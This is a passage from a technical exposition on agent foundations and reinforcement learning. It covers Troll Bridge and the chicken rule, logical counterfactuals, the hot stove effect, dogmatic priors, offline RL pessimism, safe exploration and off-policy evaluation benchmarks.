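The rule solves the five-and-ten problem but limits the agent's self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own understanding of itself, and that it might delete the rule if it could. "Tiling" is the study of which features an agent would preserve in itself and its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some tiling results for agents that maximize expected payoff. These results avoid an obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents that rely on proof.

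### From the chicken rule to exploration

An agent that reasons with probabilities needs a different form of the chicken rule. In *Troll Bridge*, an online post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, Demski describes a chain of four rules that leads from the chicken rule to random exploration.

| Rule | When the agent takes an action it does not favor |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule | It proves that it won't take the action |
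| Zero-probability rule | It gives the action a probability of zero |
| Small-probability rule | It gives the action a probability below some small $\varepsilon$ |
| Random exploration | A random draw selects the action, with probability $\varepsilon$ |

The first two rules are nearly the same if the agent assigns probability zero to whatever it can disprove. The small-probability rule extends this to actions the agent almost never takes, since it has little experience of them and probably estimates them poorly. Random exploration has much the same effect, but the randomness comes from outside the agent instead of from its own probabilities.

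The chicken rule keeps the agent from assigning zero probability to any action, so it can reason about each one without dividing by zero. Exploration makes the agent try every action, so it can estimate each action's results from what happened. Researchers in off-policy evaluation call this coverage of actions in the agent's records "overlap".

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule causes a problem of its own, which appears when an agent is deciding whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so it seems the agent could cross and get +10.

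The agent looks for proofs of the highest payoffs first. If it can prove that crossing yields 10, it crosses. If it can prove nothing useful, it stays put. As with the two bills, this order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't cross would make it cross.

Let $Q$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose $Q$ is provable and the agent crosses.
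2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Either payoff conflicts with $Q$, so arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that arithmetic also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". Arithmetic can verify that this proof exists and see from the code that the agent will therefore cross. It has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
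5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. A proof of $Q$ would therefore make $Q$ true. Arithmetic can work through steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves $Q$.

The agent finds this proof, sees that staying put yields 0, and stays. (Demski's post skips step 4, which readers supplied in the comments.)

Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross in this version. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. Demski objects to how the agent evaluates crossing. The agent should be unsure what would happen, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as though stepping onto it could make arithmetic inconsistent.

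### Refusing however small the loss

An agent that weighs risks should do better. Suppose it follows the zero-probability rule and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, but stays put if the payoffs are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

Suppose again that $Q$ is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it could cross only because of the zero-probability rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. A proof of $Q$ would therefore make $Q$ true, so by Löb's theorem $Q$ is provable. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing and stays.

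The size of the loss makes no difference. Let $L$ be the loss from an explosion and $q$ the agent's probability that crossing would cause one. Crossing is worth the risk if

$$10(1-q)-Lq>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{10}{10+L}.$$

With a loss of 10, the agent should cross if it thinks an explosion is less than 50% likely. With a loss of 0.000001, it should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. It refuses to cross in both cases, since the proof makes $q$ equal to 1. Demski considers this an outright mistake because the agent could have crossed safely.

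Several readers doubted that the argument applies to an agent with limited reasoning, which might cross before it found the proof. Demski replied that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it sees and eventually see this one, and pointed to Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners, but acknowledged that a limited search might not find the right proof.

### Exploring does not help

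The agent might learn that crossing is safe if it could try the bridge, so Demski considers an agent that explores by tossing a coin on a small share of rounds to decide whether to cross. A coin toss is also a dumb reason for crossing, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on those rounds. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would cross only because of a coin toss or the zero-probability rule, and both end in an explosion. The earlier proof therefore still works.

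*Troll Bridge* states without proof that even a long record of success does not protect an agent that gets its probabilities from a simulated betting market. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each round, and then find the proof against crossing and stop.

An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can also fail if the troll punishes exploration. Suppose a learner starts out expecting −5 from crossing. It crosses only when it explores, gets −10 every time, and never learns that crossing is safe when it isn't exploring. But a learner that starts out expecting +5 crosses on its first non-exploring round, gets 10, and keeps crossing. Demski sees this as a different kind of failure because it depends on the learner's initial expectations, whereas the agent that reasons logically refuses to cross regardless of what it believed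 at first.

The troll could also punish any crossing that a history of good crossings does not justify. No learner could then build up such a history, so every learner would fail. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that this isn't a real Troll Bridge problem either, because the learner has no way to succeed. In the original problem, the agent could cross safely but chooses not to.

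### Is the refusal sane?

Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with refusing to cross. One put the agent's reasoning roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, and therefore proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up and I should stay here.

Demski replied that working out the consequences of an action should almost never involve the thought "I would have to be insane to do this". Suppose a chess player could force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only weak players endanger their queens and that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and so rejects a good move because of what making it would suggest about the player.

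The commenter answered that the thought may be quite reasonable for someone who really might be a weak player. Demski agreed, but maintained that the reasoning must not be circular, with the move looking foolish only because bad moves would follow, and bad moves following only because the move is foolish. Demski was willing to consider that the agent restricted to proofs might be reasoning sanely. That defence does not apply to the probabilistic agent, which could take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is foolish.

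Another commenter suggested that the agent's valuation is correct for a spectator who knows the agent's code. Such a spectator should expect an explosion on seeing the agent step onto the bridge. But the agent has to decide what to do, so it needs to know the effects of crossing rather than what crossing would reveal about its logic. The kidney-stone figures involved the same distinction between observing a treatment and forcing it.

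In evidential decision theory, an agent values an action by what it would expect if it learned it had taken that action, whereas in causal decision theory it values the action by what the action would cause. Demski argues that proof-based agents are essentially evidential, because they add "I cross" to what they know and deduce what follows.

Demski does not expect many real agents to meet such a troll, and uses the example to test theories of counterfactuals. Demski describes the chicken rule's problem here as a catch-22. An agent without the rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but the rule makes the Troll Bridge proof possible.

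One reader proposed letting the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful, or return to its earlier beliefs. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other conclusions had become reliable. An agent that returned to exactly its earlier beliefs would find the same proof again. If it changed those beliefs to avoid the proof, it might be able to infer from the change what it was trying to forget.

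### Counterfactuals ranked by length of proof

Another repair uses proof length to choose between the conflicting payoffs an agent may be able to prove for an action it rejects. In the basic five-and-ten problem, the proof that the $10 bill yields $10 takes only a few lines, while the spurious proof must use Löb's theorem. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if a result has a short proof from some assumption, and its opposite has only a much longer proof or none, then the result would have happened if the assumption had been true.

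Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had suggested something similar in 2011. Slepnev replied that a malicious choice of proof system could make some proofs longer than others and so bring the traps back.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that the idea fails even without such tampering. In the example, action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. It can't prove this, so it takes action 2. Since arithmetic is consistent, we would say that action 1 would have yielded 10. But there is a short proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

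1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent.
2. Since the agent took action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10.
3. Arithmetic can verify that proof, so it can prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
4. The world pays 10 for action 1 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic has proved its own consistency. No consistent system can do that, which contradicts step 1.

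Arithmetic cannot prove that the agent would not get 0. If the agent searches only proofs of up to $n$ characters, arithmetic can prove that action 1 yields 10, but the proof must be longer than $n$ characters, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore gives the wrong payoff, and it also implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

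The diagnosis of the counterexample is that step 2 reasons backward, from effect to cause. The proof search causes the agent's choice, but the argument starts from a different choice and infers a different search result. This inference is logically valid, but it isn't how we imagine choosing differently. Ranking proofs by length can pick the right payoff in the plain five-and-ten problem, but it doesn't remove such backward steps. Demski notes that Troll Bridge was originally devised as an argument against ranking proofs this way.

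### Surgery on a graph of logical facts

In causal decision theory, an agent models the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into its own action so that it can't infer anything about why it acted, then sets the action to a chosen value and follows the consequences forward. On an ordinary causal graph, however, the agent still defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

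Soares and Fallenstein consider a graph that also contains logical facts. One node represents the output of the agent's program, with arrows to both players' actions. Changing that output changes both actions, so the agent cooperates with its copy. A similar graph could represent an opponent that matches the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from the earlier example, cooperating yields $0.8\times2+0.2\times0=1.6$ on average, and defecting yields $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$.

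If we had such a graph, surgery on it would deal with the five-and-ten problem and block the backward step in Troll Bridge. But nobody has shown how to build one from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognize its own program inside another machine, even if it were disguised or written in a different programming language. The 80% opponent is harder still, because it isn't a copy of the agent.

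Soares and Fallenstein describe a second obstacle, which would remain even with a complete graph. If we change one logical fact, we need to know which others change with it. An opponent that runs the agent's code obviously changes too. It is much less clear whether the change affects an opponent that acts on a rough model of the agent, or a program whose output happens to correlate with the agent's without referring to the agent. Searching for proofs makes the graph unnecessary, because a proof can trace these connections wherever they occur, but it also brings back the spurious proofs.

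### Reasoning about a stand-in

An agent that imagines a simpler program in its place avoids the spurious proof about the $10 bill. The method also works for the probabilistic Troll Bridge. A program that simply crosses has no zero-probability rule, so the troll lets it cross. The agent therefore values crossing at 10 and crosses safely.

The method of judging each action by a stand-in that always takes it fails when others respond to how the agent decides. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma reads its partner's code and cooperates only if the partner would cooperate with it and defect against a defector. The opponent would defect against a stand-in that always cooperates, which would get 0, and against one that always defects, which would get 1. An agent that relies on stand-ins therefore defects and gets 1, although a program that cooperated conditionally would get 2.

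The agent also has to find every place in the world where its program is running, so it can put the stand-in there. Nesov considered a subtler replacement, a program that behaves exactly like the agent but that the proof system cannot analyze, so the system could not rule out any action. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov concluded that this replacement achieves little, because anyone who could find all the copies would already have solved the hard part of the problem.

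### Demski's subjective theory

The other repairs look for a correct procedure for working out what would have happened. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests treating counterfactuals more like probabilities. Probability theory requires an agent's beliefs to fit together but doesn't prescribe a single correct starting belief. An agent could likewise start with its own views about what each action would lead to, subject to some basic rules. One rule is that what the agent expects from an action must match what happens if it takes that action, so it can test a counterfactual belief by acting on it.

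Demski gives the agent two valuations of each action. The conditional value is what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken the action, and the counterfactual value is what it thinks the action would bring about. It uses the counterfactual value to choose. Demski argues that the two should agree in practice, because an agent whose two values differed would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the agent must not calculate one value from the other, so they can still differ inside a hypothetical argument.

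This blocks the Troll Bridge proof. Suppose the conditional and counterfactual values are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The proof assumes that $Q$ is provable, which lowers the conditional value of crossing to −10. The counterfactual value can stay at +10, so the agent still crosses because crossing looks good, and the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof of $Q$ would no longer make $Q$ true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The conditional value can then also stay at +10, and the two values never differ in any real situation. The five-and-ten derivation fails for a similar reason, because a proof that the $10 bill yields nothing would not force the agent to value it at nothing.

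The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two values differed. Demski answers that such a troll punishes everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory. Evidential agents don't cross anyway, so nobody could succeed and the problem would no longer show a mistake.

Demski acknowledges that the theory is unfinished, because nobody has worked out rules that keep the two values together in practice without forcing them together in hypothetical arguments. If the rules are too weak, an agent can keep a false belief about an action it doesn't take. Suppose a small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 only if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take the big box alone. The agent takes the big box alone and gets $10. It may still believe that it would have got $11 by taking both, although anyone who takes both gets $1. Demski looked for a way for the agent's internal betting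 market to correct this belief and did not find one. One possible remedy, which Demski admitted "sounds like a huge hack", is for the market to offer bets on an action's result, refund them if the agent doesn't take the action, and ignore proofs about the action when pricing them.

Forced exploration would test such beliefs, but Demski deliberately leaves it out because an agent that had to try everything would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. Demski's agent experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides.

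A commenter found a more basic weakness. The agent's counterfactual values must come from some system of reasoning, and a troll could blow up the bridge if *that* system were inconsistent. If the system resembles ordinary logic, the same proof works inside it. Demski called this a serious concern. The proposal avoids the problem only if the counterfactual system is too weak to carry out the proof, and Demski had no way to guarantee that. The proposal allows a rational agent to cross, but it doesn't show that refusing to cross is irrational.

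Vladimir Nesov's rule and Demski's theory both concern agents that reason logically about themselves. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, describes a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Infra-Bayesianism changes standard probabilistic decision theory to cover worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully, and worlds that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world, and if that description is correct, the agent should eventually do at least as well as the hypothesis guarantees.

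Kosoy asked Demski for a case where such an agent would fail because it did not respect logic, meaning it did not become certain of whatever it could prove. Demski had no example, and thought it quite plausible that these agents would solve Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that made them fail. That would solve the problem without explaining how to reason about it correctly. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge in an infra-Bayesian form of logic, but did not know what would result.

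The approach also depends on what the agent can safely learn. Kosoy said learning is possible if the world contains no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. For the support company, deleting the only copy of a customer's records could be a trap.

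## Why learning agents keep false beliefs about untried actions

Most learning agents learn about their options by trying some of them and remembering the results, rather than by proving anything about them. This gives them evidence only about the actions they take, which are mostly the ones that already look good. A false belief that an action is bad can last forever, because it keeps the agent from testing that action.

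### The hot stove effect

Option A always gives a reward of 1. Option B gives 3 or 0 with equal chance, so it is better on average, at 1.5. An agent that tries B once and trusts the result has a 50% chance of getting 0. If it does, it switches to A for good and never learns that the 0 was bad luck. If it gets 3 instead, its estimate of B is just as wrong, but it keeps choosing B, and the estimate falls toward 1.5 as more results come in.

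Averaging doesn't remove the problem. Let the agent start with B and switch to A as soon as B's average drops below 1. We can keep score by adding up what B has paid beyond what A would have paid. A 0 lowers the score by 1, a 3 raises it by 2, and the agent switches when the score first falls below zero. Let $q$ be the chance that the score ever falls by one level. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise the score has risen by 2 and must fall three levels, so

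$$q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12q^3,\qquad q=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 62\%.$$

This agent abandons the better option even more often than the one that relied on a single result, because it has more chances to get a run of bad results. Requiring it to try B ten times before its first decision would lower the rate to about 24%.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They offer it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. The agent in the example doesn't dislike risk, but it usually ends up with the safe option.

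Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners that sample an option less when it looks inferior, without abandoning it completely. If a learner tries B once more after a 0 but nine more times after a 3, its final estimate averages 0.75 in the first case and 1.65 in the second. The overall average is 1.2, although the true value is 1.5.

In later work, Denrell used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and in-group bias. If people avoid a group after one bad encounter, they miss the later encounters that would correct their impression. These explanations show that selective experience could produce such patterns, but not how much of people's actual caution or prejudice comes from it.

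### Beliefs that fit everything the players see

Even without bad luck, an agent can start with a false belief, act sensibly on it, and never see anything that contradicts it. In one small game, for example, Ann decides whether to hire Ben to make her deliveries, and Ben, if hired, decides how carefully to work.

| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann makes the deliveries herself | 1 | 0 |
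| Ann hires Ben and he is careful | 2 | 2 |
| Ann hires Ben and he is careless | 0 | 1 |

If Ann let Ben make the deliveries, he would be careful, because that pays him more. But she thinks he would be careless, so she makes them herself, and they can repeat the game a thousand times without her seeing any evidence against her belief.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses the best response to their own beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, requires each player's choice to be the best response to what the others would actually do. Ann's choice doesn't meet this requirement, since hiring Ben would give her a payoff of 2.

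Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that the definition restricts beliefs only through the outcomes players observe, so it ignores what they may know about each other's aims. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version in which players use that knowledge. If Ann knew what Ben stood to gain, she could work out, without hiring him, that he would be careful. That reasoning requires an opponent with known aims, so it wouldn't help the support company predict whether a deleted account held the only copy of a customer's records.

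### A prior that forbids deviation

Even a perfect reasoner that considers every possibility can keep false beliefs about actions it never tries. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of such a reasoner. It gives a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a badly chosen prior can keep even AIXI on almost any fixed course of action.

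Their construction starts with an ordinary prior and a policy $\pi$. They add one more environment, which behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They make this environment $1/\varepsilon$ times as probable as all the ordinary ones together. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a course of action's value is a weighted average of its future rewards, so

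$$\text{value of deviating}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the odds in favor of hell are 10 to 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most 0.091, even if it would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary environments. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. The odds are still 10 to 1 after a million steps, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that never deviates.

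Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, even though guessing at random would get about half. The agent's forecasts of its own rewards still become accurate, so checking those forecasts would not reveal the problem.

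The result depends on hypotheses that contain a hell. If the agent considered only environments where it could recover from every mistake, and looked far enough ahead, it would learn to act optimally. Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory definition of a natural prior, which makes it hard to dismiss the dogmatic prior as unnatural. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to other classes of environment, so switching to one of those classes does not avoid the problem.

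A common remedy is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the hell, about one draw in eleven would be an ordinary environment. The agent could then deviate, and a single reward afterwards would prove that the hell did not exist. But if the hell were real, the agent would have no chance to experiment again after deviating.

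### Overvaluing actions that aren't in the records

An agent that learns only from fixed records tends to make the opposite mistake. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with a standard algorithm of the time on three kinds of records: a million steps from an agent that acted with a lot of random variation, the experience of another agent as it learned, and a million steps from a trained expert. In the second experiment, the agent that learned only from records did much worse in every trial than the agent that chose the actions, even though both used the same algorithm and data. The agent trained on the expert's records soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, and failed.

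These algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, by moving it toward

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards, and $\pi(s')$ is the action the *new* policy would take next. If the records don't contain that action, its value is a guess. The policy picks the action with the highest value, so it favors actions whose guessed values are too high, and the formula passes those errors back to earlier steps.

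Because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, even uncommon errors can change its choice. For example, it might have one recorded action worth 1 and 20 unrecorded actions worth nothing. If each unrecorded action has an independent 10% chance of being overestimated at 2, the agent has an 88% chance of preferring a worthless action.

An agent that can act will try the overvalued action, get nothing, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors can even help during ordinary learning, because they encourage exploration. An agent that learns only from fixed records gets no new results to correct them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in several Atari games, where the algorithms then in use performed worse than the policy that had produced the records.

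Fujimoto and colleagues addressed the problem by training a second model to imitate the recorded actions and letting the agent choose only among actions close to that model's outputs. The agent then has fewer chances to act on a bad guess, but it also can't discover that an unfamiliar action is good.

### Pessimism and its price

Pessimistic methods generalize this caution. They choose the policy with the highest value in the worst case consistent with the records, rather than the one with the highest estimated value. Some do this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In the support company example, if we ignore chance error, a pessimistic method would choose the successor without its delete tool, because that version has a lower worst-case harm rate than the full successor or the older agent.

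The main theoretical attraction is that the records need not cover every policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value, $L(\pi)$ a valid lower bound on it, and $w(\pi)$ the gap between the two. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest lower bound, then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)\;=\;J(\pi)-w(\pi).$$

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the records cover well, even if they contain little data about other policies. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this condition single-policy coverage, in contrast to the all-policy coverage that methods without pessimism generally need.

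An agent penalized for uncertainty may never try something better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot-machine arms. The agent's data cover only the first arm, which pays 1 unit on half of its pulls. If the penalty is large enough, the agent pulls that arm forever, even if the second pays far more. The paper instead trains a Bayesian agent to do well on average across the possible payout rates. Once it can act, this agent tries the second arm and then settles on the better one. If the trial took ten of 100 pulls, the agent would lose about 4 units, compared with always pulling the first arm, if the second paid 10% of the time, and gain about 40 if it paid 90% of the time.

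Removing the penalty brings back the overvaluation. To limit this, Ni and colleagues' agent learns several models of the world and plans far ahead in them, often for 64 to 512 steps. At a discount of 1% per step, a guess about value five steps ahead keeps 95% of its weight, but a guess 256 steps ahead keeps only 8%. The agent stops a simulated run when its models' predictions differ too much, so it still avoids relying on predictions far from the records.

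Across 33 benchmark datasets, Ni and colleagues' method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones and set new records on seven. It did best when the recorded behavior was poor, which is when imitating that behavior does the most harm. Most methods for learning from fixed records were still pessimistic when they presented this work at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Their results show that pessimism isn't always necessary for good average performance. There is still a case for pessimism when a single bad action could be ruinous, because average performance can be good even when there is a small chance of disaster.

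### A theory that requires tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make testing part of the definition of a rational agent. Their agent faces a long series of choices and states, each time, how much reward it expects. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. "Choose B and expect 1.4" would be one. The theory has two requirements:

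1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

These requirements rule out the hot stove effect. An agent that has settled on A can't keep estimating more than 1, so the hypothesis about B outbids it in every round. The agent has to test B, and B pays 1.5 on average, which is more than the hypothesis promised. With no grounds for rejection, the agent must raise its estimate to at least 1.4, and then it must earn that much, which it can do only by choosing B. The same argument works for any promise below 1.5. (The theory scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the argument.)

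Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify that option with limited computation, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" is right every time the agent follows it. The agent therefore takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, whatever it can prove about itself.

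Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does not consider what reward an untaken option would have given, and one of their examples shows why. The first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the first option could always conclude that the second would have given 1, but it would get 0 every time it switched for that reason. Under their theory, the agent learns to take the first option.

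One way to show that such agents can exist is to describe an agent that holds an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each one gets an allowance that shrinks over time and still adds up to infinity, so even a discredited hypothesis eventually gets another test.

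### When a test can't be undone

In one version of the auction, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose a safe hypothesis always has enough to bid 0.5 and correctly predicts its reward, while the second hypothesis on the list predicts a reward of 1 but gets 0. Over a million rounds, the second hypothesis receives about 3.6 in allowances. It loses just over 0.5 each time it wins, so it controls the agent about seven times, the first within a handful of rounds. Seven rewards of 0 hardly affect the average over a million rounds, but if those actions caused irreversible disasters, even one could do unacceptable harm.

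Smaller allowances make bad tests rarer but also delay good ones. The tenth hypothesis on the list would need about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds to accumulate enough allowance for its first winning bid, even if its advice were excellent.

In an interview on AXRP, Oesterheld acknowledged that the agent will occasionally make a disastrous decision if a hypothesis recommends one. He noted that we can ignore a forecaster and still check later whether the forecasts came true, but if we ignore advice to exercise more, we never find out whether it was good. The theory is also myopic, because the agent counts only the current round's reward. An action that earns a high reward now and ruins every later round would pass the theory's tests. Oesterheld suggested also rewarding hypotheses for discounted future results, but had not analyzed this in detail.

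The difficulty also arises outside auctions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Such an agent must then keep trying everything, because in some possible environment consistent with its experience, one more try of a neglected action would bring perfect rewards from then on. If each try of a dangerous action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will almost certainly either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability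 would mean being badly incapacitated.

A guarantee of optimality doesn't prevent an agent from keeping false beliefs about untried actions, since it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent stuck in a trap with no good options is acting optimally. Leike and Hutter considered AIXI's failure to explore a defect, while Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for such an agent to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Both judgments can be right, because the agent's record looks the same whether the danger it avoids is real or imaginary.

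Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, such as a person, choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. They prefer this to having the mentor veto dangerous actions, because a person may avoid a complicated, unfamiliar plan without being able to recognize it as dangerous. The support company could likewise have its staff decide on deletions while the agent learned from the results, but the company's records would then cover only the deletions that staff were willing to make.

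## How estimates from records fared in benchmarks and in sepsis care

The only sure way to check an estimate from records is to run the policy, which the estimate is meant to avoid. Researchers can do this harmlessly in a simulator. They run a logging policy, give its records to an estimator, and then run the target policy in the same simulated world to see how far off the estimate was. In intensive care, researchers have applied the same estimators to patients' records but could not run the target policy to check the results.

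### Thirty-three estimators in eight simulated worlds

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight environments, ranging from small grids to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and repeated every experiment ten times with fresh records. They varied the number of steps, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment, and the difference between the target policy and the policy that produced the records.

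In one comparison, Voloshin and colleagues tested the common belief that long tasks are the main cause of bad estimates. The logging policy took a certain action 10% of the time. At first, the target policy took it about 12% of the time, and the task lasted 10 steps. They then either lengthened the task to 100 steps or raised the target policy's rate to 90%. Either change raises the largest possible importance weight for a record to about 3.5 billion. The table shows the typical error with 50 records, as a share of the true value.

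| Method | 10 steps, 12% | 100 steps, 12% | 10 steps, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the records | 8% | 7% | 200% |
| Weighting whole records | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4% | 24% | 81% |
| Weighting situations | 4% | 2% | 12% |

Like the learning algorithms in the previous section, fitted Q evaluation learns the value of each action by working backward from later results. Its estimates worsened much more with the change of policy than with the longer task. Weighting situations instead of histories worked well in this small world, but was less reliable when the situations were images, because it needs a good measure of how similar two situations are.

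No method was consistently the most accurate. A blend of fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimate did best most often, coming within 10% of the lowest error in 30% of the experiments. Fitted Q evaluation alone came that close in 24%, and no method that only weighted records did so in more than 7%.

Which methods did best depended heavily on the conditions. In long tasks with similar policies and a good description of each situation, fitted Q evaluation was among the best methods half the time. When the description left out important information, fitted Q evaluation was never among the best, while the blend was in about a quarter of the experiments. In long, random tasks with very different policies, the standard doubly robust version of fitted Q evaluation was near the top only 2% of the time, compared with 31% for fitted Q evaluation alone. The doubly robust correction helps little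 when large weights add more noise than it removes.

A method can rank near the top and still be inaccurate. In Enduro, which lasted 1,000 steps, the methods that predict results did not convincingly beat a plain average of the old policy's scores, which ignores the new policy.

### More realistic records

Voloshin and colleagues' experiments assumed overlap. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a harder test from simulated robots, with 10 to 96 target policies per task. They didn't supply the logging policy's probabilities, because many real systems mix learned behavior with hand-written business rules and cannot record those probabilities. So the methods that use weights had to estimate them from the records.

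Fu and colleagues scored each estimator in three ways. Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the policy's true value. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the policies, with 1 for perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reverse order. Regret is the loss from picking the policy with the highest estimate, or the best policy on a shortlist of those with the highest estimates.

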